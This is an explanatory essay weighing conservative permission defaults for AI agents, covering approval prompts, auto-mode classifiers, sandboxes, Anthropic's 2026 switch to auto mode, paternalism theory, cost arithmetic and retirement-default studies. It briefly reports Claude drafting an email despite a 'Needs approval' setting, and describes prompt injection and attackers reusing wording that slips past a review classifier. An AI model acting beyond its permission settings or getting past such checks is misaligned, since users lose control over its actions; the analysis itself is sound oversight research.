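# The case against conservative defaults for AI agent features

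## What conservative defaults are and why agents ship with them

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's output can edit files, run commands, send messages or spend money. Vendors must decide how much of this an agent may do without a person's approval. Many choose a conservative default, which means that an agent feature is off, or the agent must ask before acting, until the user changes the setting. They do this because agents make mistakes, some of which can't be undone. Critics answer that the setting wastes much of what agents can do and protects people less than it seems to.

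### From a request to a result

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to tidy up the old branches in a repository. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a branch is a separate line of work within it. Teams open a branch for each change, merge it into the main line when the change is ready, and then tend to forget about it.

The model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to list every branch with the date of its last change. The program around the model runs the command and returns the output to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead. A call to delete a branch has no effect until the program executes it, and any permission check happens before then.

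The gap hardly matters for most steps of the tidying. Listing branches is harmless, and deleting a branch already merged into the main line loses almost nothing. But an old branch can still hold unmerged work, and if the agent deletes it from the shared server as well as the laptop, it may delete somebody else's work.

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers all the usual ways of handling that step. Under manual approval, the agent reads files in its working folders freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's current manual page, *Choose a permission mode*. At each stop, the user gets an approval prompt and allows or denies that one action. The programmer sees the text of the delete command and answers. Deleting forty stale branches could take one prompt or forty, depending on how the model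 bundles the commands.

A user who tires of these prompts can write an allow rule, which lets a type of action run without one. The user then approves a whole class of commands in advance. Such rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows every command of git, the program that manages the repository, lets the agent delete branches as well as list them, and nobody checks which branch is being deleted. Users can also write deny rules, which block the commands they cover in every mode.

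Under automated review, a second model allows or blocks each action instead of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewing model is a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It would probably let the agent delete merged branches but not unmerged ones from the shared server, though this depends heavily on how it interprets the word "old". After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic wrote most of the criteria the classifier applies, but users and administrators can add their own.

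A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, so whoever configures it decides in advance where damage can happen. An agent in a sandbox with no network connection could delete every branch in its local copy of a repository without affecting the shared server. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

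In bypass mode, actions run without manual approval or automated review. Anthropic named the switch for it `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. A few checks remain, including deny rules and a prompt before commands that would wipe critical folders, but the agent could delete a branch without asking unless the programmer had written a rule against it.

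### Two settings under one name

A "conservative default" can mean that a feature is opt-in, so it stays off until the user switches it on, or that it is available from the start but asks for permission each time. Anthropic used both approaches for Claude Code's computer use, which lets the agent click and type on the user's real desktop. The feature shipped off by default and, once switched on, asked before each action.

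Features that are off by default and features that prompt the user are worth distinguishing because they burden different people in different ways. Leaving a feature off mostly hurts users who never find the switch, and they get no sign of what they are missing. Prompts take a little of every user's attention at each step, and all users notice them. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. If a vendor turns a feature on for everybody but keeps its prompts, more people can use it, but the prompts also interrupt more people.

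Vendors reverse both kinds of default. Anthropic's help page for administrators, *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, describes a feature that moves an ordinary chat into a cloud environment when a task needs to run code or work with files. For existing organisations on the company's Team plan, it was off until an owner turned it on. Anthropic set 1 December 2026 as the date for switching it to on by default, with the option to turn it off. That option ends on 1 February 2027, the date set for ending the older separate experience.

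### The four claims and the safety case

Critics argue that conservative defaults leave useful capabilities unused, because many people never change a setting, and that the defaults favour users who know which settings to change. They also argue that developers who set these defaults decide for people what risks they may take with their own files and money, and that the defaults produce prompts that users approve without reading.

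One reason to keep autonomy opt-in is that an agent can misread a request or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (prompt injection). Some of the resulting actions can't be undone, while a user who tires of approval prompts can turn them off in a minute. The harm may also fall on someone who had no say in the setting, such as a colleague whose branch the agent deletes. A user who has deliberately turned autonomy on has at least learned that it exists and carries some risk.

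Even if the first three claims are all true, conservative defaults could still be justified, because the added safety may outweigh the drawbacks those claims describe. The fourth claim is more damaging because, if people approve prompts without reading them, the prompts don't provide the safety that was supposed to justify those drawbacks. But this applies only to features that ask for approval, since keeping a feature off doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

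In the same week of March 2026, Anthropic made parts of the case both for and against conservative defaults. In its launch post *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company called its existing permissions "purposefully conservative" and safe, but complained that they kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A day later, its engineers wrote that answering many approval prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to the prompts.

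### What users can choose between

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, then examined five commercial agents by hand. They begin by observing that no single rule suits everyone. A vendor might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to send a passport number.

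The proposals date from 2024 to 2026 and come mostly from academic papers. Twelve try to spare users the work of spelling out permissions, for instance by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Eleven express the rules in a formal notation. Twelve enforce them deterministically, meaning here that ordinary code or the user checks each action, rather than an AI model. No proposal does all three, although the two authors think one could. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

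Michael and Roesner examined the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to automate decisions in ways users could barely see or steer. OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, by contrast offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without asking.

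The oddest case was Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude. It offered three settings for each tool: always allow, blocked, and "Needs approval". Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without prompting the user, and the browser's log marked the action as requiring no approval. Users could prevent this only by cutting off the tool. The paper distinguishes this behaviour from Claude Code's auto mode, which users can turn on and off. According to the paper, a product can default to asking and still give only the appearance of control.

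Two companies made all five products, and the code is closed, so the review had to infer how enforcement works from what appeared on screen. It also did not measure harm, so it cannot show which extreme is safer. It does establish that some of the complaint about prompts is really about the lack of a decent alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, summarises the finding in much the same terms. It also mentions an experiment by Yan that compared per-action approval and automated review with a third option, policies about consequences that users write themselves.

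### How Anthropic reversed its default

Auto mode is the clearest case of a vendor giving up a conservative default. Until August 2026, new Claude Code users got manual approval by default and had to find auto mode themselves.

Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans and planned to extend it to Enterprise customers and API users within days. Developers had to enable it with a command, then switch to it inside a session. Anthropic warned that the classifier might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous, and that it would sometimes block harmless ones. The company still recommended using the feature in isolated environments.

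The mode became available to more users over the next months, but the default did not change. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that the mode reached the individual Pro plan that week. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) added it on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where users had to set a variable to opt in. On 10 July it became generally available to all Claude Code users.

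Anthropic reversed the default a month later. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026), published by 9to5Mac, reported that the change took effect that day. Users who had pinned their own default kept it, and some who had set a different one saw a single prompt offering the switch. The change therefore mainly affected users who had never chosen a default. The product prompted them for approval before most actions in July but mostly did not in late August, even though they had not changed any settings.

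Anthropic justified the move with tests, some run in-house and some commissioned, in which auto mode did at least as well as human approval on every safety measure. It also expected longer unattended runs and more finished work, which would benefit its business as well as its users. It kept one piece of the old advice, that people should review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

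In its August announcement, Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in "for now" on Enterprise plans, the API and outside cloud platforms to give administrators time, and promised to make it the default there in the coming month. The change took somewhat longer. Anthropic's Claude Code release notes record it on 25 September for outside cloud platforms, and on 28 September for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider. Anthropic had also begun to start some scripted sessions in auto mode, but on 16 October it returned several kinds of them to manual approval. Usually nobody is at the keyboard to answer a script's prompts, so in practice manual approval tends to mean that Claude Code refuses whatever the script's author did not allow beforehand.

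On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Most users of those apps are presumably not programmers and will be less able to recognise a risky command. The company said it would email Enterprise administrators before the change reaches their organisations, but the announcement doesn't include a date for that change. As of early December 2026, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode by default, though administrators can still pin a different starting mode or disable auto mode.

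In early June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a default similar to the one Claude Code had until August. Michael and Roesner found that Codex asked the user by default and that its automated review was off until switched on. Once on, the review applied to every tool in the session, with no way to exempt one. Codex also has a Full Access mode, its nearest equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode.

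### What each kind of evidence can show

Anthropic's reversal is a bet that a classifier protects average users better than they protect themselves. Theory can't settle that empirical question, but it can establish when a vendor may choose for its users and who should bear the consequences of a bad choice. Those questions still apply after the reversal, because a vendor that removes the prompts is also choosing for its users.

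The default effect is people's tendency to end up with whatever option is preset. Experiments can isolate this effect by changing only the preset, but whether results about other kinds of settings apply to an agent that can delete files is a matter of judgement. Usage data come from agent products themselves and show who turned a feature on, but they don't establish on their own whether everyone else declined it or never found it.

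To learn whether people stop harmful actions, a researcher has to plant some and measure the catch rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer stops. Participants in such a study are often guarding files that are not theirs, so they may care less. Permission records from working products come from real users with something to lose, but a high approval rate could equally mean that users are careless or that the requests are harmless. Tests of automated review can measure both the catch rate and false blocks, the harmless actions that a reviewer stops. The results depend on which actions the testers picked, and deliberate attacks differ greatly from routine work such as tidying branches.

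Interviews and surveys record what people say they want from an agent, which may differ from what they do when it prompts them for the fortieth time. Incident reports show that a kind of harm happens and often explain how, but they do not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate how often the harm occurs.

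## Arguments from theory about paternalism, safe defaults and the cost of asking

The oldest argument for keeping autonomy opt-in comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing systems that guard stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, requires a system to refuse access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that whoever writes the rules for a large system will overlook some cases. If the rules list permissions, an overlooked case ends in a refusal that somebody soon complains about, whereas if they list prohibitions, it ends in access that nobody may ever notice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the idea to a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in and which insiders use only in an emergency.

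The principle suits AI agents well, because people give them open-ended requests and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode checks for dangerous kinds of action, so a harmful action of a kind nobody described will tend to run, whereas under manual approval it would wait for a person's decision.

But a prompt passes the decision to the user rather than refusing access, and if the user says yes out of habit, the overlooked case still ends in access, just as quietly. Only a feature that is off fully satisfies the principle. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted on quick complaints, but a user who keeps getting needless prompts can silence them with an allow rule far broader than the case that annoyed them. Saltzer and Schroeder were alert to this danger, and another of their eight principles is that protection should be easy enough to use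 that people routinely apply it correctly.

Their glossary includes a precursor of the approval prompt, the "prescript", which is a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It gives them a moment to consider whether they need it. They are judging their own need, whereas an agent's user judges a program's request, often to run a shell command that the user did not write and may not understand.

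### Whether a preset restricts anyone

The charge of paternalism can't by itself favour default-on. A critic of opt-in can accept all the points above and still object that the risk belongs to the user, so the vendor shouldn't set it. The standard reply is that somebody has to. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a company cafeteria director who learns that the order of the food affects what people eat. The director could arrange it for the customers' good, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, but must arrange it somehow. Likewise, whoever ships a coding agent must choose whether it prompts users by default.

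Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if its makers aim to influence people's choices in a way that leaves those people better off. By that definition, a vendor isn't being paternalistic if it ships approval prompts to avoid lawsuits or to protect the user's colleagues, or if it drops them to sell longer unattended runs. The motive matters because people often treat a default as advice. Friedman, in *libertarian paternalism*, argues that an employee who doesn't know which option is better can sensibly follow the default, but only while the employer picks it to suit employees. Once people realise it was picked for another purpose, they no longer have that reason to follow it. Friedman had governments in mind, but there is similar reason to suspect a vendor that profits when agents run longer, or one that mostly fears bad publicity.

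Defaults do have an advantage over rules that bind everyone. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) gives the example of a law requiring airbags in every car, which also binds the buyer who would rather have spent the money on a trip. A default would let that buyer decline. A default that takes one step to change barely restricts someone who knows about the setting, understands it and is free to change it.

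But each of those conditions fails for some users. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off ChatGPT's approval requests, so for its users asking was mandatory rather than a default. An employee whose administrator has disabled auto mode has no choice either. Some switches also take more than one step to reach, as auto mode's did at launch. Thaler and Sunstein would let a cafeteria move the desserts to another part of the building, provided they weren't hard to find. A setting that users can learn about only from a command-line manual is arguably hard to find.

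Counting the steps needed to change a setting also misses most of the effort. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a 2009 paper on retirement saving, Carroll, Choi and colleagues distinguish the inconvenience of changing a setting from the mental work of deciding what to change it to. Switching an agent's permission mode takes seconds, but deciding whether a classifier is good enough for a particular repository takes much longer, and most new users have little information to base that decision on. Because of the default effect, an opt-in setting can determine what many users end up with even though it forbids nothing. A vendor that knows this can't disclaim responsibility for the result just because users could have changed the setting.

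The same applies to default-on, since a careful user can restore manual approval just as easily. But the two defaults differ in what can happen before the user finds the setting. Under opt-in they lose some time and get less done, while under default-on they may lose a database that changing the setting won't bring back. This is probably the best argument for caution that doesn't involve other people, but it covers only some actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the tool and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who approved it. Most of a coding agent's steps read files or make edits that the repository's history can reverse. The argument therefore supports stopping before the few steps that can't be undone, which is a much narrower default than asking before nearly everything.

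### Who is inattentive

*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed a standard for judging paternalistic policies, called asymmetric paternalism. Under this standard, a good rule greatly helps people who would otherwise make mistakes and does little harm to everyone else. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a common example. It helps employees who would have forgotten to join, and those who don't want a pension can opt out.

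Manual approval is a plausible default because an expert can switch it off and a newcomer who never opens the settings gets some protection. How much protection depends on whether the newcomer reads the prompts, and there may not be many people who ignore settings but read forty commands carefully. Someone who ignores both will click through the prompts, working more slowly than in bypass mode and little more safely. Automated review may protect that person better, since it doesn't depend on their attention. Leaving the feature off would protect them better still, but they would lose everything it could have done for them.

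Prompts also don't easily meet the requirement that a rule place little burden on other people. Changing a setting once takes little effort, but careful users who decide to keep manual approval have the larger burden of answering prompts all day.

A standard that separates careful people from careless ones also fits agents badly because the default can itself make careful people careless. Enrolling employees in a pension plan doesn't make them worse at thinking about pensions, but approval fatigue can make a careful programmer careless within a morning.

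### Making the user choose

A vendor could instead preset nothing and make every user choose. Thaler and Sunstein do not regard this as an escape from paternalism, because many people would rather not have to choose. Carroll and colleagues, who call this approach "active decisions", studied a large financial company that used it until November 1997. The company gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan, and it enrolled far more of them that way than it later did under ordinary opt-in. About 5% never returned the form, and the company treated their silence as a no, so even this scheme had a default, though the company did not publicise it.

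The same work includes a model of when forcing a choice is best. Each employee has an ideal savings rate that the planner can't see, and changing the rate takes more effort at some times than at others. Waiting for an easy moment is sensible, but people who overweight the present keep putting the change off. If employees have similar ideal rates and don't procrastinate much, the planner should set a default near the middle of those rates. If they procrastinate badly and their ideal rates differ, the planner should make everyone choose right away. If their ideal rates differ widely but they procrastinate only a little, it can be best to set a default that suits some employees and is so wrong for others that they leave it immediately.

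That last result conflicts with Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion that a planner who can't measure people's welfare might pick the default that the fewest people leave. It could also justify manual approval as a default annoying enough to make people think about what they want. But in the model, employees who leave the default move to their own ideal rate, whereas an annoyed programmer may well switch to bypass mode because that is the most obvious way to stop the prompts.

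Agents seem to meet the conditions for active choice. People want different limits, as Michael and Roesner's example of the passport details shows, and few will make time for permission settings. The difficulty is expertise, because Carroll and colleagues prefer a default where the planner knows more than the people choosing. They would let employees choose how much to save, which most people have some idea about, but would preset how the plan invests the money.

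A similar division could work for agents. New users can't compare a classifier's catch rate with their own when tired, but they do know whether a folder has a backup, whether other people use the repository, and which accounts they would never let a program access. Developers could ask about these things during setup and use the answers to choose the permission mode. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that employers could make employees who stayed out of the plan choose again every year. Agent users might instead choose again after a few sessions, when they have seen what the agent does.

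### Consent, and people who never gave it

Another argument for opt-in concerns fairness more than outcomes. People may take risks with their own property, but others can expect them to live with the consequences only if they knew about the risk and accepted it. Switching autonomy on at least resembles acceptance, while installing an update and then finding the agent running commands unasked does not. If the agent deletes something in the second case, the vendor bears more of the responsibility, morally if not always legally.

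One weakness of this argument is that users may understand very little of what they accept when they click. Someone who turns on a mode to get rid of prompts may not have considered that the agent could wipe a database. Accepting a mode also isn't the same as accepting everything the agent does in it. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted, not only whether they had allowed it. A user who hurriedly approves a command they can't read has barely consented either, although manual approval seems better in that the user accepts each action separately. Each approval also leaves a record that the vendor can use to blame the user.

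The user also can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose unmerged branch disappears, or a customer whose records the agent sends to the wrong address. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the classic objection to paternalism, allows society to restrain people to prevent harm to others. Sunstein likewise says in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudges, which leave people free to choose otherwise, are not enough for harms to third parties.

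Possible harm to colleagues is a stronger reason for caution than harm to the user's own files, but it doesn't really support a default. If the danger is serious, users shouldn't be able to turn off the protection in one step. Even if they keep manual approval, their colleagues' protection depends on the attention of someone who doesn't bear the loss. The argument better supports limits that the user can't lift, such as a server that rejects the deletion of shared branches or an account that has no permission to email customers. With those in place, the permission mode matters much less to third parties. But many small teams have nobody to set such limits, and in those teams a cautious default may be the only protection colleagues get.

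### One reviewer for everyone

Automated review carries a risk of failing for every user at once, which is much smaller with human reviewers. Suppose that 10,000 users each face the same harmful command, and that reviewers catch 83% of such commands on average. If 10,000 people decide independently, about 1,700 let it through, and that number will hardly vary from one such command to the next. If one classifier gives every user the same verdict, the average is also 1,700, but nobody is harmed 83% of the time and all 10,000 users are harmed the other 17%.

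Thousands of wiped disks on one afternoon are harder for a vendor or an insurer to handle than the same number spread over a year, though an individual user has little reason to care about the difference. Attackers make the problem worse, because someone who finds wording that gets past the classifier can use it against every user until the vendor notices. The catch rate for ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate for deliberate attacks. And if the vendor builds the agent and its reviewer from similar models, the reviewer may misread "old branches" the same way the agent did and let it delete the wrong one.

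The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the arithmetic. People who read the same misleading prompt in the same product will make similar mistakes, and a classifier's verdict can vary with the rest of the session and with any criteria that users and administrators have added. A vendor can also fix a classifier for everyone in one release, but nobody can fix human attention that way. To guard against common failure, a product needs a second safeguard that fails in a different way. Manual approval could be that safeguard, but a sandbox or a backup would work as well and wouldn't interrupt anyone.

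### What an approval is worth

Several of these arguments depend on how much a user's approval reduces risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an approver, the agent plans and works alone, and stops only for obstacles it can't resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a sign-off. An observer can only watch the agent and press an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before doing something dangerous poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

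They were discussing AI companies' safety frameworks, which treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning revenue, as a threshold for risk. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one click shouldn't count as much safer than one that needs no click. The same reasoning applies to everyday permission prompts when users click without reading or want the harmful result, but not when they read the command and refuse it. Feng and colleagues treat rubber-stamping as an open design problem, and they also think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, so their work gives critics of prompts only limited support.

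Even a prompt that people read can take more effort than it is worth. Herley (2009) made this argument about security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley argues that users are rational to ignore such advice, because it takes everybody effort every day but benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Following it makes sense only if the effort is a smaller burden than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm.

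Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website steals a password. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and Herley assumed that each spent ten hours clearing up. That averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as long as it would save even if it worked perfectly. To be worthwhile, advice that halved the risk would have to take less than 0.2 seconds a day. (Herley gives 0.36 seconds, which is the limit for advice that removes the whole risk.) The case for browser warnings about faulty security certificates was even weaker, because Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

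Approval prompts resemble those warnings, because most of them presumably interrupt harmless actions. But banks refunded most phishing losses, so victims mainly lost time, whereas nobody reimburses a user whose agent deletes a database. Herley also had an estimate of how often phishing succeeds. Without a comparable figure for agents, people tend to argue from the worst case, a habit Herley criticises in security experts. Herley didn't think all security advice was useless, and added a note telling users not to take the paper as encouragement to ignore such advice.

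### Comparing a person with a classifier

Herley's test needs one change for agents, because the alternative to a prompt is now often automated review, not an unprotected user. The comparison is easiest for a single action. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. Let h be the human catch rate and c the cost of a prompt. Under manual approval, the expected cost is the prompt plus whatever harm gets past the user:

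c + p(1 − h)L

Let a be the automated catch rate, f the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and b the cost of each false block. Under automated review, the expected cost is:

(1 − p)fb + p(1 − a)L

Setting the second expression below the first and rearranging shows that automated review is cheaper when:

h < a + (c − (1 − p)fb) / (pL)

The fraction is the saving from not prompting, after subtracting the losses from false blocks, divided by the expected loss per action. A person must outperform the classifier by this margin to justify the interruption.

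This example uses p = 0.001, c = $0.10, b = $1, a = 0.83 and f = 0.004. The values for a and f come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode. The other values and the losses below are invented, though $0.10 is about the cost of six seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour.

| Loss if the harmful action goes ahead | Human catch rate above which prompts are cheaper |
|---|---|
| $500 | 1.02 (impossible) |
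| $1,000 | 0.926 |
| $5,000 | 0.849 |
| $50,000 | 0.832 |

With $500 at stake, automated review costs about 9 cents per action, nearly all of it from harm that the classifier misses. Prompting the user costs 10 cents by itself, so it would be more expensive even if the user caught every harmful action. With $50,000 at stake, automated review costs about $8.50 per action. Prompting a user who catches 90% of harmful actions lowers that to $5.10, but prompting one who catches 70% raises it to $15.10.

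Prompts look much better when the alternative is bypass mode. At $500, it is then worth asking any user who catches more than a fifth of harmful actions. The case for manual approval could therefore have been right before automated review existed, and be wrong now.

As the loss grows, the burden of asking stops mattering and the threshold approaches the classifier's catch rate. The choice for the most serious actions therefore depends only on whether people catch more than the classifier does. If they catch less, automated review is better at every level of loss, as long as a prompt is a greater burden than the expected false blocks. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold of the same form for choosing between an agent and a chatbot, in which extra time and friction also matter less as the loss from failure grows.

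The result is very sensitive to p, which nobody has measured well. If one action in 100,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000, the threshold for a $50,000 loss goes back up to 1.02. The result also depends on whose loss counts. If a mistake costs $50,000 but the programmer bears only $500 of it, a programmer who considers only their own loss should drop the prompts, while their employer may want to keep them.

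The comparison omits some considerations that favour prompts. It uses average losses, so it ignores the risk that one classifier fails everywhere at once. It also treats each action separately, although one bad step can spoil the steps that follow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect on later steps in a conceptual model of how much to review. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When the harm reaches 80% of the review cost, the figure falls to 8%, and when it exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything. But the model counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it effectively assumes a perfect reviewer.

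The comparison also omits factors that weaken the case for prompts. It treats h as fixed, although approval fatigue should lower it as prompts accumulate, and it treats c as fixed, although the cost of an interruption depends on what else is going on. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that need missing information from the same person, and they count the costs of notifying, answering and waiting separately. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, because every question delays the others. An agent with other work to do should often ask earlier, since it can keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating questions cut total costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. These savings may not carry over to approval prompts, because their agents ask for information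 rather than permission and always get correct answers. Still, better timing could lower the cost of prompts without removing any.

The comparison also assumes one mode for every action, but a vendor can use different modes for different actions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes agents that decide at each opportunity whether to stay silent, ask, assist or act, by weighing the benefits against the downsides of interruption, questioning, mistakes and lost privacy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a simpler approach, in which the vendor sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. A person who sees three prompts a day may well read them. But a rule that allows every git command is too broad for this kind of sorting.

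## Experiments on what people do with default settings

One complaint from critics of conservative defaults is that when a feature ships switched off, some people who would benefit from it never switch it on. The best evidence about such people comes from retirement plans, where researchers have followed employees for years after an employer changed the default.

### Automatic enrolment in retirement plans

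Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs up each new hire at a preset contribution rate and puts the money in a preset fund. Employees can change the rate or the fund, or opt out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared people hired before automatic enrolment with people hired under it.

Madrian and Shea found that participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. A substantial fraction of participants kept the preset rate and fund, although few of the employees hired earlier had picked that combination. Automatic enrolment presumably did more than save people paperwork, because otherwise they would have moved to the rates and funds their colleagues were choosing. Madrian and Shea attributed the result to inertia and to employees taking the preset as investment advice.

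Later studies show that these effects can be large. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites research from the fund manager Vanguard in which over 85% of new hires participated under automatic enrolment, nearly double the earlier rate. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a firm that preset the contribution at 2% of pay. In their fourth month, employees hired after the change were 72 percentage points more likely to be contributing than those hired before it, and 68 points more likely to be contributing exactly 2%, so nearly all the extra savers were contributing at the preset rate.

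This supports the critics' point that low uptake of an opt-in feature is poor evidence that the people who left it off don't want it. But high uptake of a feature that is on by default is equally poor evidence that people do want it. Even if most Claude Code users stayed in auto mode after August 2026, Anthropic could not infer that they preferred it.

### The average effect and its spread

Defaults appear to affect choices beyond retirement saving, which could be a special case because it is dull and easy to postpone. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that each compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (*d*), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, the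 difference was about 27 percentage points.

The average is a bad forecast for any particular product, though. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were too close to zero to show an effect in either direction, and two were negative, meaning fewer people ended up with the option when it was preset. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for the default effect. People may keep a preset because changing it takes more effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs, but effort made no detectable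 difference. The result for effort is weak because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Outside the laboratory, that difficulty can differ greatly. Chile, for example, went from letting people decline organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

The recommendation effect matters for agents because the obvious remedy for an overlooked opt-in feature, a more prominent switch, may not help much if users read "off" as a warning from the vendor. Defaults also had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services, which may be the category closest to software settings.

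### The dispute over publication bias

Journals tend to publish experiments that worked, which inflates any average taken from them. Nudge researchers began arguing about this when Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges, which include reminders and menu layouts as well as defaults, and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for missing studies in a letter, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) got about zero in a second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

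Defaults belong to a group of nudges that change the structure of a decision, so the relevant average is the one for that group, not the headline number. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced it from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43. The data were about equally consistent with some effect and with none. When the team kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. They also noted that some nudges might work even where the average was zero.

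Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), who write the blog Data Colada, argued in *Meaningless Means #1* that neither average meant anything. They looked up the two most extreme food studies in the pool. One found that people ate more pasta when a cafeteria served them a 50% larger portion (*d* = 3.08). The other found that people were slightly less likely to order a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in their own section (*d* = −0.24). Barbara Rolls, who worked on the pasta study, replied that it had involved no nudge. Simonsohn and colleagues consider it obvious that defaults work, and they suspect that this is why researchers often don't bother to test them, so the bias could instead make the average too low. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check likewise suggested that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80, but such checks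 are unreliable when results vary this much.

The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while the corrected models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. The models can therefore produce an average near zero only by inferring that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. Among true effects in the intended direction, Maier and colleagues' model still implies an average of 0.26. This is a fair criticism of "no evidence", but that average is less reassuring than it sounds, because the positive half of any spread has a positive average. A vendor can infer from it that some nudges work, but not which ones.

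The evidence that defaults affect behavior holds up fairly well in this dispute. The retirement studies use employers' records of whole groups of new hires, and selective publication could hardly produce a 72-point gap inside one firm. But the dispute does weaken the case for applying the estimate of 0.68, or 27 points, to a new product.

### How the effect shrinks

Choi and colleagues pose a more serious challenge because they accept that automatic enrolment works and ask how much of its effect is left after several years. Some of them had helped establish the original effect. They studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in the contribution rate, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

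The policies raised saving by an average of 0.6% of income, based on what employees actually did. The estimate was 2.6% when projected forward from the first year, as early studies did, and assuming that 85% of employees would accept the annual increases.

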